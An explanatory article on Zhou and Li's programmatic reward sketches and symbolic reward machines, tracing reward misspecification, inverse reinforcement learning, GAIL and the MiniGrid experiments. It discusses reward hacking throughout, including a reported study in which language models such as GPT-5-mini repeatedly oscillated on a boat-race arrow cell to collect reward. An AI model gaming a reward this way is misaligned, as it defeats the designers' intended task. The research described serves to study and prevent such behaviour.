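# Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li on programmatic reward design and symbolic reward machines

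## Why rewards go wrong, and how they were written or learned before 2021

Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li are computer scientists whose joint work at Boston University concerns reward functions, the rules that give a learning agent a number for each step it takes. Boston University's *Wenchao Li* page places Li's research "at the intersection of formal methods and machine learning". Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a written specification. In two papers they presented at conferences in 2022, Zhou and Li proposed that an engineer write the structure of a reward function, leave the numbers blank, and let an algorithm infer them from an expert's example runs. The structure is a program in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) and a finite automaton in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic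 Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022). Both papers build on older ways of writing or learning rewards.

### Reinforcement learning and the boat race

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step it observes the state s of its environment, takes an action a, and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which the agent does not know in advance. The agent chooses actions using its policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network. Each attempt at the task produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average total reward per trajectory.

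The simplest reward function gives a reward once, when the agent finishes the task, and many test environments come with one by default. It is hard to get wrong, but learning from it is slow because an agent that starts out acting at random must stumble on a complete solution before it receives any signal. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, which can introduce errors. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the reward function rewards and what the designer wants. Reward hacking occurs when an agent exploits such a mismatch to collect reward without doing the intended task.

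A small example is the boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments on grids. The agent should sail clockwise around a ring of eight cells, four of which carry arrows. It loses 1 point on every move and gains 3 when it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow. A full lap therefore brings 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight moves, or half a point per move. But an agent that backs off an arrow cell and re-enters it gains 3 − 2 = 1 point in two moves, which is also half a point per move, so the two behaviors are equally good by the reward function. Leike and colleagues also keep a performance score that the agent does not see, clockwise moves minus counter-clockwise ones, which is 8 for a lap and 0 for moving back and forth. An agent trained on the visible reward alone finds the back-and-forth movement by itself, according to *Traversing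 the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026).

Language models can fall into the same loop with no training on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the boat race into text and gave it to several models without explaining the rules. In one run, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single arrow cell after step 36, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Having to guess the goal seems to explain only part of the failure. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, which is still less than half of the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without that instruction.

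Zhou and Li single out a similar danger. If a designer sets the reward for completing one stage of a task too high, the agent may keep repeating that stage instead of moving on to the next.

### Inferring the reward from an expert

One response is to infer reward functions instead of writing them. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm receives an expert's trajectories, called demonstrations, and searches for a reward function under which the expert's behavior is optimal. But infinitely many reward functions meet this condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behavior optimal.

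Less trivial cases are more troublesome. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain them with a result from 1999 on reward shaping. Take any reward r, assign an arbitrary score Φ(s) to every state, and define

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Along a trajectory that runs on indefinitely the added terms cancel in pairs, and all that remains is −Φ of the starting state. Since that amount is the same for every policy, the best policy under r is also the best under r̂, and no quantity of optimal demonstrations can tell the two apart. (The arrow payments in the boat race lack this cancelling property, which is one way Leike and colleagues account for the loophole.) The choice starts to matter when the environment changes. A learned reward may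 have the old environment's next states built into it, and the policy it favors in a new environment can then be the wrong one.

Early IRL methods resolved the ambiguity by adding a criterion, such as choosing the reward that separates the expert from other policies by the widest margin, or the one that leaves the expert's behavior as random as the data permit. The designer had to supply numerical features of each state. The reward was a weighted sum of those features, and the algorithm found only the weights. Many of these methods were slow because they solved a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjusted the weights.

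### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, removed both the feature list and the inner loop. Their method, GAIL, trains two networks against each other:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces a batch of trajectories.
2. A second network, the discriminator, takes state-action pairs from this batch and from the expert's demonstrations, and adjusts its weights to tell the two sources apart.
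3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, with the discriminator's verdicts as the learning signal, so that actions which pass for the expert's become more likely.
4. The cycle repeats, ideally until the discriminator can do no better than chance.

Zhou and Li write D(s, a) for the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, with high values for the agent, but most modern implementations assign high values to the expert, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes. On the harder of Ho and Ermon's nine control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It needed few demonstrations, but about as many steps in the environment as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

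GAIL yields a policy and no usable reward. Once the agent matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, and a constant carries no information about the task. Fu and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the discriminator's form, adapting an earlier formula for whole trajectories to single steps:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Here f is a neural network that outputs one number for each state-action pair, and π is the agent's current policy, whose probabilities the algorithm looks up. Suppose exp(f) is 0.8 for some action and the agent takes that action with probability 0.2. Then D = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, so the discriminator rates the pair as probably the expert's. The policy update makes the action more likely, and D falls to 0.5 when the action's probability reaches 0.8. The discriminator can then no longer tell the agent from the expert, but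 f keeps its learned values. At the optimum, f equals log π_E, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. The expert's policy is optimal for that reward if the training objective also includes a bonus for randomness in the policy, as it does in this line of work.

So the method recovers a reward function, but one that scores an action by how likely the expert was to take it in the training environment. Fu and colleagues found cases where such a reward only encouraged the agent to mimic the expert after the environment changed. They reduced the problem by splitting f into a reward term and a separate shaping term.

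Zhou and Li object that this repair leaves f a neural network, in which no single weight stands for the reward for entering an arrow cell. A designer who has noticed the loophole in the boat race would want the penalty for backing off an arrow cell to be at least as large as the reward for entering it. This condition is an inequality between two numbers in a handwritten reward, but with a network the designer can test it and penalize violations only on sampled states, and cannot read off whether it holds in other states. GAIL and its successors require little from the designer beyond demonstrations, and they have no natural way to include what the designer already knows.

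### Reward machines and sketches

Reward machines go to the other extreme. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) observe that the person who programs a reward knows its structure and so has little reason to hide it from the agent. A reward machine is a finite automaton, meaning a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. After each step, a labelling function, which the designer also supplies, identifies the events that just occurred. Those events and the machine's current state determine its next state and the reward.

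Their running example is an office robot that must deliver coffee without stepping on the decorations. The machine has two working states, "no coffee yet" and "has coffee", and an end state. Picking up coffee moves it from the first to the second and gives no reward. Reaching the office in the "has coffee" state ends the task and gives a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task and gives no reward. The reward for entering the office is thus 1 or 0 depending on what happened earlier, which no function of the robot's position alone could express. The policy needs both the machine's state and the environment's state as inputs.

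A machine of this kind would close the loophole in the boat race. It could have four states, one for each arrow cell, and reward the agent only for entering the next arrow cell in clockwise order, so re-entering the same cell would earn nothing. But a finite automaton has finite memory, so it cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count of the agent's visits to a state. The designer also has to specify every event, state, transition and reward value, which Zhou and Li argue becomes cumbersome as tasks grow more complex. Other researchers had by then learned the automaton from an agent's experience, but people still assigned the rewards by hand.

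Sketching, a technique that Armando Solar-Lezama developed in the 2000s for program synthesis (the automatic construction of programs), divides this work between a programmer and a synthesizer. The programmer writes a partial program and marks the missing details as holes, written ?1, ?2 and so on. The synthesizer then searches for values that make the completed program correct. A sketch for the boat race might give a reward of ?1 for entering an arrow cell clockwise and ?2 for backing off it, subject to the symbolic constraint ?1 + ?2 ≤ 0. The programmer keeps control of the structure and need not guess the numbers. The synthesizer needs a test of correctness, which in the common variant called programming by example is a list of inputs with their correct outputs. A reward designer has no such list, because an expert can demonstrate how to sail the course but nobody can say what the correct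 reward for each move is.

### Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning

Zhou and Li had already combined a written specification with demonstrations in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017), presented at a verification conference in 2018. Most demonstrations show how a task succeeds and seldom how it fails, so their method has the user state a safety requirement in a probabilistic logic, for instance that the chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps be at most 20%. After each round of IRL, a model checker, a program that computes such probabilities from a model of the environment, tests the new policy. If the policy fails, a second program extracts a counterexample, a set of unsafe trajectories whose combined probability exceeds the limit. The learner then looks for reward weights that rank the expert above the policies found so far and the safe policies above the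 counterexamples, shifting its emphasis from imitation toward safety until a policy passes. On an 8×8 grid, the expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell, but none of its 10,000 demonstrations did so. Ordinary IRL learned from them where the goal was but nothing about the danger, and its policy entered unsafe cells with probability 82.6%. With the 20% limit, the probability was 19.0%. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, stricter safety limits reduced performance. The unconstrained policy kept the pole up for 165 steps on average and broke the safety rule with probability 49.1%. Under a 10% limit, these figures fell to 136 steps and 7.2%, and under a 5% limit the policy lasted only 83 steps. Zhou and Li proved that the algorithm, given a safe policy to start from, always returns a safe policy at least as close to the expert as that one. The guarantee applies only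 to the model of the environment, which for the cart they had to build from sampled data. The method also kept the old restriction that the reward be a weighted sum of features supplied by the designer, R(s) = ω·f(s). On the grid, those features measured the distance to the four cells with the highest or lowest true reward, so the designer had in effect told the learner which cells mattered. A reward of this form also depends only on the current state, so it cannot reward an event the first time it happens and not the second.

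### The three test tasks

Zhou and Li test the methods in both 2022 papers on tasks where that kind of memory matters. The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of gridworlds released by Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues in 2018. In DoorKey the agent must pick up a key, unlock the door in a dividing wall and reach a green goal tile. In KeyCorridor it must search several rooms for a key, unlock the one locked room and pick up a colored ball inside. In ObstructedMaze it must also pick up a ball, but most rooms are locked, other balls block the way, and the keys are inside boxes that the agent has to open.

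The agent sees at most the 7×7 tiles in front of it, and walls and closed doors can block part of that view, so it has to remember what it has already seen. Objects and doors change places from one attempt to the next. The agent receives the default reward only when it reaches the goal tile or picks up the target ball. Zhou and Li measure performance by this reward, averaged over many attempts, with a maximum of 1. The agent can carry only one object at a time, so in KeyCorridor it must put down the key before it can lift the ball, and in ObstructedMaze it can hardly avoid picking up and dropping the same objects several times. If the designer rewards every pick-up, the agent can exploit the same loophole as in the boat race and collect rewards by repeating an action without finishing the task.

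## Programmatic Reward Design by Example, AAAI 2022

Zhou and Li presented their method for completing reward programs at AAAI, a large general AI conference, in 2022. A reward sketch takes the agent's trajectory so far and returns a list of rewards, one for each step. Because it reads the whole trajectory, it can count earlier events and reward an action differently the second time the agent takes it.

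### The DoorKey sketch

For each step of a trajectory, the DoorKey sketch calls an event detector, a function that the designer also supplies. The detector reads the latest state and action and returns a label such as "unlock door" or "drop key", and the label determines the reward:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal | ?1 |
| Unlock the door | ?2 |
| Close the door | ?3, or 0 once the penalties for closing would add up to more than ?2 |
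| Pick up the key | ?4, or 0 if the agent has already unlocked the door |
| Drop the key | ?5, or 0 if the agent has already unlocked the door |

All other steps give no reward. To apply the rules about the key, the sketch counts the unlocking events in the trajectory. If the count is above zero, the key is no longer needed, and handling it brings no reward or penalty. To apply the rule about closing the door, the sketch multiplies ?3 by the number of closings so far and adds ?2. If the sum is below zero, it gives 0 instead of the penalty.

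The cap on closing penalties is meant for early training. Closing the door is a wasted move, but an agent that still acts more or less at random will do it often. Zhou and Li warn that if the penalties add up, the agent may learn to avoid the door permanently. The cap also puts two holes inside an if-condition, so unlike in early IRL, the total reward is not a weighted sum of the unknown values.

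### Five constraints on five numbers

The structure alone does not prevent reward hacking. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, picking up the key gives 0.5 and dropping it subtracts 0.2. An agent that repeatedly picks up the key and drops it gains 0.3 per cycle. After ten cycles it has earned 3, three times the reward for reaching the goal, without having to go near the door.

The designer can rule out such values with the symbolic constraint ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0. If picking up the key earns a reward of 0.5, dropping it must then carry a penalty of at least 0.5, so repeating the cycle never produces a net gain. This also holds with discounting, because an agent holding the key must take the penalty for dropping it before it can earn the pick-up reward again, and later rewards count for less.

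The full constraint for DoorKey consists of five conditions, all of which the values must satisfy:

- **Goal:** ?1 is at least as large as every other hole.
- **Unused key:** ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0.
- **Unlocking:** ?2 is at least as large as ?3, ?4 and ?5.
- **Closing:** ?3 ≤ 0, so closing the door never earns anything.
- **Mild penalty:** the penalty for closing the door stays small compared with the reward for unlocking it.

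The paper's appendix prints the mild-penalty condition as ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0, which is almost certainly a sign error. According to the accompanying text, the condition limits the penalty, which requires the sum to be at least zero. If ?2 = 0.6, the printed inequality requires ?3 to be −0.6 or lower, so it sets a minimum penalty and no maximum. It would also disable the penalty almost entirely, because with any ?3 below −0.6 the sum in the sketch's if-condition is negative at the first closing, and the agent can close the door without penalty. With the inequality reversed, ?3 can be −0.2, for example. The agent is then penalized for its first three closings, and the cap applies from the fourth on.

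Even the corrected constraint allows many different values for the five holes. Setting them all to zero satisfies every condition, and so does multiplying any valid set by a million. Zhou and Li say that a reward program can satisfy its constraint and still be ineffective.

### What the demonstrations add

Good reward values also depend on how the environment behaves, which the designer may not know. Zhou and Li illustrate this with a small automaton that has a start, a finish and an intermediate event. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an exploring agent gets straight from start to finish in 2% of tries and reaches the intermediate event in 50%, but only 1% of the tries that reach the event go on to the finish. The detour then succeeds 0.5% of the time, a quarter as often as the direct route. A designer who rewards the intermediate event as a sign of progress will train an agent that lingers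 on the detour. Rewarding only the finish avoids this mistake, but learning is then as slow as with the default reward.

Zhou and Li therefore use an expert's demonstrations to choose among the values that satisfy the constraint. A problem in their framework has five parts: a sketch, its holes, a set of allowed values (in the experiments, all real numbers), a symbolic constraint and a set of demonstrations. The task is to find values for the holes that satisfy the constraint and make the completed program, l, explain the demonstrations.

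To say what "explain" means, they turn each program into a probability distribution over trajectories:

p(τ | l) = p(τ) exp(l(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory, l(τ) is the total reward the program gives it, and p(τ) is its probability under the environment's dynamics alone. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two trajectories are equally likely under the dynamics, one that earns 1 point more than the other is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the program, and one that earns 3 points more is about 20 times as likely. Doubling every reward squares these ratios, so the demonstrations give information about the scale of the rewards, which the constraint does not fix. The demonstrations are also evidence against the all-zero program, under which an expert's trajectory is no more likely than aimless wandering that is equally probable under the dynamics.

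Ideally, p(τ | l) would equal the expert's distribution for every trajectory, but a sketch can rarely achieve this. For example, the DoorKey sketch gives no reward for walking, so an expert who walks straight to the key and an agent that wanders around first get the same total reward. Zhou and Li therefore settle for the program whose trajectories are hardest to distinguish from the expert's.

### The algorithm

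As in GAIL, telling the two apart is the job of a discriminator. Zhou and Li build theirs from a neural reward function f, using the formula of Fu and colleagues with one change. Where that formula had the policy's probability for an action, theirs has the exponential of the reward l_t that the candidate program gives at step t:

D_t = exp(f(s_t, a_t)) / (exp(f(s_t, a_t)) + exp(l_t))

D_t is again the estimated probability that the step came from the expert, and it is 0.5 when f and the program give the same reward. For a whole trajectory, the algorithm multiplies the values for the individual steps. It then repeats the following round:

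1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces a batch of trajectories.
2. The algorithm computes rewards for the batch with the most likely program so far, and a standard reinforcement learning method updates the policy with them.
3. A network called the sampler proposes 16 candidate programs, each with its own values for the holes. The algorithm computes the rewards that each candidate gives on the same batch and on the demonstrations.
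4. The neural reward f changes its weights to separate expert from agent more accurately, which raises its output on the expert's steps and lowers it on the agent's.
5. The sampler shifts its proposals toward candidates under which the discriminator mistakes agent trajectories for the expert's and the expert's for the agent's. A penalty steers it away from values that break the constraint.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the most likely program and the trained policy. Unlike in GAIL, the policy learns only from the program. The neural network f helps find the numbers, and the designer can discard it afterwards.

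#### Why there is a sampler

The usual way to improve a set of numbers is to calculate how the score changes with each one and adjust them in the direction that improves it. This works poorly when the numbers are inside a program. In the DoorKey sketch, a tiny change in ?3 can flip the if-condition for closing the door, so that the reward jumps from ?3 to 0. This jump can't be predicted from the slope on either side of it.

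The sampler outputs a mean and a variance for each hole, which together define a Gaussian distribution over sets of values. The algorithm draws its 16 candidates from this distribution, scores each one, and adjusts the sampler to make high-scoring sets more probable. This adjustment needs only the scores, so the algorithm doesn't have to differentiate the program. An additional entropy term favors a wide distribution, which discourages the sampler from settling on one answer too early. The mean serves as the most likely program.

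Running 16 programs on every trajectory could be slow, since the sketches search through past steps. Zhou and Li run these searches only once per trajectory, with the holes left as variables, and then insert the 16 sets of values.

#### What importance sampling does

A candidate's score depends on how the discriminator classifies trajectories that are typical of that candidate. To collect such trajectories directly, the algorithm would have to train a separate policy for each of the 16 candidates in every round. It instead reuses the batch from the current policy and gives trajectory i the weight

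w_i = [exp(l(τ_i)) / π(τ_i)] / Σ_j [exp(l(τ_j)) / π(τ_j)],

where π(τ) is the product of the probabilities with which the policy chose its actions. Suppose two trajectories earn the same total reward under a candidate, but the policy's action choices make one of them four times as likely. The rarer one then gets four times the weight, which corrects for the policy's habits. The environment's probabilities p(τ) cancel out of the calculation, so the algorithm needs no model of the environment, unlike Zhou and Li's earlier work on safety. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the unknown constant Z.

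For a variant that uses two independent batches, Zhou and Li prove that the estimate becomes more reliable as the batches grow, provided the policy gives every possible trajectory at least some minimum probability. In practice, the method can only reweight trajectories the policy has sampled. If no trajectory in the batch gets through the door, only the demonstrations contain information about what happens beyond it.

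#### How the constraint enters

In theory, programs that break the constraint have probability zero. But a Gaussian distribution covers all real numbers, so the sampler always has some chance of proposing a forbidden program, and a strict penalty would always be infinite. Zhou and Li therefore apply the penalty only when the most likely program breaks the constraint, and they give it a very large weight, 10⁸. Individual candidates may still violate the constraint during training. The penalty strongly favors valid values but does not formally guarantee them. However, the result is a short list of numbers, so anyone can check ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 by adding two of them.

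The discriminator's formula treats exp(l_t) like the probability of an action. Probabilities are at most 1, so every reward l_t would have to be zero or negative. But in the sketch, a negative reward means a penalty. The sampler therefore also learns a constant, which the algorithm subtracts from each reward when it compares trajectories. The policy still trains on the original rewards, so reaching the goal can earn a positive reward.

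### The experiments of 2021

Zhou and Li wrote one main sketch for each of the three MiniGrid tasks and supplied 10 demonstrations per task, all from a small version of the maze. They updated the policy with either PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, or AGAC, a 2021 method that encourages exploration and had the best earlier results on KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. They also trained both methods on the default reward alone, along with RIDE, which adds its own exploration bonus. The baselines that learned from demonstrations without a sketch were GAIL and GAN-GCL, an adversarial IRL method that learns a neural reward.

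In the 8×8 DoorKey maze, the new algorithm produced a good policy in fewer frames than PPO or AGAC needed with the default reward, while RIDE, GAIL and GAN-GCL stayed close to zero. In the small KeyCorridor maze, the algorithm again needed far fewer frames than AGAC with the default reward, and both GAIL and GAN-GCL failed. In the two-room ObstructedMaze, the algorithm was also faster than AGAC, the only method it was compared with. In that task, Zhou and Li also scaled down PPO's rewards for states the agent had already visited in the same attempt, a common aid to exploration that AGAC also uses, so the program alone did not guide the PPO agent.

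Frames measure only the agent's own experience. They leave out the work of writing the sketch and recording the demonstrations, which training on the default reward does not require.

In DoorKey, the algorithm needed about as many frames to reach an average reward of 0.8 with one demonstration as with 10. Using a single demonstration did not hurt its performance in KeyCorridor either. In ObstructedMaze, performance changed little with six demonstrations but dropped sharply with fewer, which Zhou and Li attributed to the task's complexity. A sketch with five holes leaves only five numbers to infer, and one successful run of DoorKey contains most of the events they refer to. The ObstructedMaze sketch has twelve holes and distinguishes many more situations.

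Zhou and Li then took the completed programs and used them, unchanged, to train new agents in larger mazes:

- **DoorKey:** from 8×8 to 16×16 tiles.
- **KeyCorridor:** from 6×6 to 10×10 and 16×16 tiles.
- **ObstructedMaze:** from two rooms to as many as nine.

In each case, the new agents learned in fewer frames than agents with the default reward. Fu and colleagues had found that a neural reward can encode details of the maze in which it was learned. A program that refers to keys and doors instead of positions can encode fewer of these details, although it still needs an event detector that works in the new maze.

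### How much the learned numbers contribute

The comparison with GAIL and GAN-GCL favors the new algorithm. Both methods received the demonstrations and had to learn that keys and doors matter, while the new algorithm started with a program that specified these events and inequalities that ruled out known loopholes. Their failure is evidence that human knowledge of the task helps, but it does not establish that inferring the numbers helps.

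Zhou and Li come closer to isolating the inference in a test with random values. For each task they kept the sketch and the constraint, generated three random sets of values that satisfied the constraint, and trained agents with the resulting programs in the larger mazes. The outcome differed by task:

| Maze | Random valid values | Learned values |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 16×16 | Fewer frames than the default reward | Fewest frames |
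| KeyCorridor, 10×10 | More frames than the default reward | Fewest frames |
| ObstructedMaze, full size | Competitive early on, then declining performance | No such decline |

In DoorKey, then, the structure and the constraint account for part of the gain, and the learned numbers add to it. KeyCorridor provides the strongest evidence that inferring the numbers helps, because a sensible structure with arbitrary valid numbers did worse there than no sketch at all. The decline in ObstructedMaze is what one would expect if the agents gradually found a way to earn reward without finishing the task, but the learning curves alone do not identify the cause.

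In two further tests, Zhou and Li weakened the constraint instead. In the small DoorKey maze, they removed it altogether, so the algorithm had to infer the values from the demonstrations alone. The agent performed as well as one trained on the default reward, after almost the same number of frames, but worse than with the constraint. Zhou and Li call this strong evidence for their algorithm. The agent did better than GAIL and GAN-GCL did with demonstrations of the same task, but it only matched the default reward, which requires neither a sketch nor an expert.

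In KeyCorridor, Zhou and Li kept only the constraints on the signs of the reward values. Picking up the key for the first time still had to earn at least zero, and dropping it unused still could not earn a positive reward, but the two no longer had to cancel out, so the constraint no longer closed the pick-up-and-drop loophole. The agent still learned in fewer frames than with the default reward, though training was less stable than under the full constraint. The demonstrations apparently made up for some of the missing inequalities, perhaps because an expert has little reason to keep picking up and dropping a key.

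These tests partly answer the objection. They show that the learned numbers are better than arbitrary valid ones, based on three random sets per task. No test gives GAIL or GAN-GCL the event detector's labels, which would show how well a neural reward does with the same knowledge of the task. The tests also don't include numbers that an engineer chose by hand and adjusted after watching a few training runs. That is the obvious alternative to collecting demonstrations and running the algorithm for someone who has already written the sketch.

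Most of the human effort goes into writing the sketch. The DoorKey sketch is about 15 lines long, and the ObstructedMaze sketch is about 40, plus helper functions that search the agent's history. Zhou and Li named reducing this effort as their next goal.

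## Symbolic reward machines and hierarchical Bayesian inference, ICML 2022

In July 2022, Zhou and Li presented a second version of their idea at ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In this version, the engineer draws an automaton, called a symbolic reward machine (SRM), instead of writing a program. The numbers are still holes that an algorithm infers from demonstrations, but the criterion is different and simpler.

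### What an SRM adds to a reward machine

Zhou and Li define an SRM by six components:

- a finite set of states
- a starting state
- a set of accepting states, such as the one the machine reaches when the agent finishes the task
- a set of predicates, each of which is true or false of the agent's trajectory so far
- a set of reward terms, each of which turns the trajectory so far into a number
- a set of transition rules

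A rule has the form (q, ψ, r, q′). If the machine is in state q and the predicate ψ, called the guard, is true, the agent receives the reward r for its latest step and the machine moves to state q′. If no guard is true, the machine stays in the same state and gives a constant reward, normally 0. Zhou and Li use deterministic machines, in which at most one guard can be true at a time.

An ordinary reward machine stores nothing about earlier steps except its own state, although its reward may be a function of the latest step instead of a fixed number. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) restates this general definition. An SRM can count how often the agent has opened a door and test whether the agent has ever held the key. Both its guards and its rewards can contain holes, so an inferred number may determine when a rule applies as well as how much reward it gives. The agent does not observe the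 machine's state, so its policy network needs some memory of its own, which Zhou and Li provide with either a recurrent network or a stack of the last four observations.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use the same name for a different formalism and argue that Zhou and Li's version is overcomplicated. If a reward term can read the whole trajectory, one sufficiently elaborate term can replace the entire automaton. They are right about expressive power, and the DoorKey program from the AAAI paper had no automaton states. The states mainly help a human reader see which rewards apply at each stage of the task. Other extensions add memory more uniformly. Counting reward automata add counters to a reward machine, and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack.

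### Rewards that depend on history

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current step. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes Markov rewards, and SRMs break that assumption. To justify this, Zhou and Li cite a theorem from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). Abel and colleagues considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture.

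One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If a Markov reward makes both of them optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state, so the two policies that use the same action everywhere are also optimal, even though they fail the task. A reward function with memory avoids this because it gives a reward only when the agent chooses different actions in the two states.

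The theorem gives only limited support to SRMs. It rests on a counterexample for each kind of task, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out, and the three maze tasks are not among them. In KeyCorridor, success means picking up the ball, and the default reward already expresses that. Abel and colleagues distinguish between a reward that defines a task and "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. Their theorem is about defining tasks, but the counters in an SRM are bread crumbs. Abel and colleagues also doubt that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. An SRM largely avoids this problem because the engineer chooses in advance the few facts about the history that matter, leaving the algorithm only a handful of numbers to infer.

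### The KeyCorridor machine

In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door, put down the key and pick up a ball. Zhou and Li first tried an ordinary reward machine with values they set by hand: 1 for the ball, 0.5 for unlocking the door, 0.1 for opening a door or dropping the key, and −0.1 for closing a door or picking up the key again after unlocking. After 5 million steps, the agents had learned nothing useful. An SRM with the same values plus counters and conditions did better. Performance rose again when Zhou and Li moved the 0.1 from dropping the key to finding it, and the values inferred from demonstrations gave the best results.

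The counters are mainly for door openings. The agent has to open doors to find the key, but if every opening earns a reward, it can keep looking for doors to open and never finish. If openings are penalized, it may stop exploring. The engineer could also write the correct route into the machine, but that is laborious and the result would not work in other mazes. In the AAAI program for this task, Zhou and Li kept a list of door positions and rewarded only the first opening of each door, up to a limit.

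The SRM treats the reward for finding the key, ?2, as a budget and pays for openings in advance. Until the agent has the key, opening a door earns ?5 only if

n × (?8 − ?5) + ?2 > 0,

where n is the number of openings so far and ?8 is the penalty for closing a door. Suppose, for illustration, that finding the key is worth 1, opening a door 0.1 and closing one −0.1. The condition is then n × (−0.2) + 1 > 0, which is true for the first four openings and false from the fifth on. An agent that opens four or more doors therefore collects 0.4. When it finds the key, the machine deducts this advance and pays 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Openings and key together bring exactly 1, no matter how many doors the agent opened. (The formula for the deduction in the appendix contains ?3, the reward for dropping a used key, where the explanation requires ?5.)

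Each opening uses 0.2 of the budget although it earns only 0.1, which leaves room for closing penalties. An agent that also closed four doors would lose 0.4 and still have a net gain of 0.6 when it found the key. A second budget, taken from the reward for unlocking the door, covers any openings between finding the key and using it.

The symbolic constraint for this machine includes the condition ?5 − ?8 ≤ ?2, which keeps a single opening within the budget. Neither set of handwritten values appears to meet it, because they assign 0 or 0.1 to finding the key, while one opening uses 0.2. If the machine in that first comparison used the same budget formula, it never rewarded an opening before the agent had the key. Its advantage over the ordinary reward machine, which gives 0.1 every time, may then come largely from withholding this reward. The comparison includes numbers that an engineer set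 and revised by hand, which the AAAI experiments lacked. But the engineer revised them only once, and the inferred values beat two settings that the constraint would have excluded.

### Inferring the numbers in layers

The discriminator needs a reward function that it can adjust smoothly, one batch of steps at a time. An SRM is unsuitable because its rewards can jump, like those of a reward program, and depend on whole trajectories. Zhou and Li connect the two through a model with three layers:

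1. A set of values for the holes completes the machine, which then gives a reward l_t at each step t.
2. A hidden reward equals l_t plus random noise ε, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The same ε applies to every step of a trajectory.
3. A neural reward function f approximates the hidden reward. The discriminator uses f to judge whether a step came from the expert or the agent.

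The discriminator is the one that Fu and colleagues introduced, with f + ε in place of f.

The method is hierarchical because the hole values determine the distribution of the hidden rewards, which in turn determines how probable the labels "expert" and "agent" are. It is Bayesian because the algorithm looks for a distribution over hole values, given that the labels are correct. Computing this distribution exactly is impractical, so Zhou and Li derive a lower bound on the log-probability of the correct labels under a completed machine l:

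log p(correct labels | l) ≥ max over f of [J(f) − KL(p_f ‖ p_l)].

J(f), which is essentially GAIL's objective, measures how well f separates the expert's steps from the agent's, averaged over the noise. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the noisy rewards around f with those around the machine's output.

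For two Gaussians with variance 1 and means a and b, the divergence is simply (a − b)²/2. The link between f and the SRM therefore reduces, up to a constant factor, to a squared error:

Σ_t (l_t − f(s_t, a_t))².

J(f) does not contain the hole values. The sampler only has to satisfy the constraint and find hole values that bring the machine's rewards close to f. Zhou and Li summarize each round in three steps: train f to distinguish the expert from the agent, fit the sampler to f, and train the policy with the most likely machine. The update of f also includes the squared error, which pulls f toward rewards the machine can express. The sampler and the constraint penalty otherwise work as in the AAAI algorithm.

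The AAAI algorithm favored candidates that fooled the discriminator, and it had to reweight the current policy's batch to score each one. Such scores become unreliable when a few trajectories receive most of the weight. The squared error needs no weights, because it compares every candidate with f on the same steps.

The disadvantage is that the machine now copies f, which at the optimum is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Zhou and Li prove that the added noise preserves this solution. Suppose an expert at the locked door with the key always unlocks it, but on ordinary steps takes any particular action with probability 0.37. Then f is log 1 = 0 for unlocking and about −1 for an ordinary step. The algorithm subtracts a learned constant from the machine's rewards before comparing them with f. If the constant is 1, the best fit gives unlocking a reward of 1 and an ordinary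 step a reward of 0. In this example, the reward for unlocking reflects how predictable the expert is at the door, which need not match how much unlocking contributes to finishing the task. The structure and the constraint have to correct for the difference.

### Results and ablations

The experiments repeated the AAAI setup, again with 10 demonstrations per task. In all three tasks, the algorithm reached higher returns in fewer frames than PPO or AGAC did with the default reward. GAIL, GAN-GCL and the exploration method RIDE stayed near zero throughout. Zhou and Li note that these baselines failed even though they use or generate dense rewards, while an SRM rewards relatively few steps.

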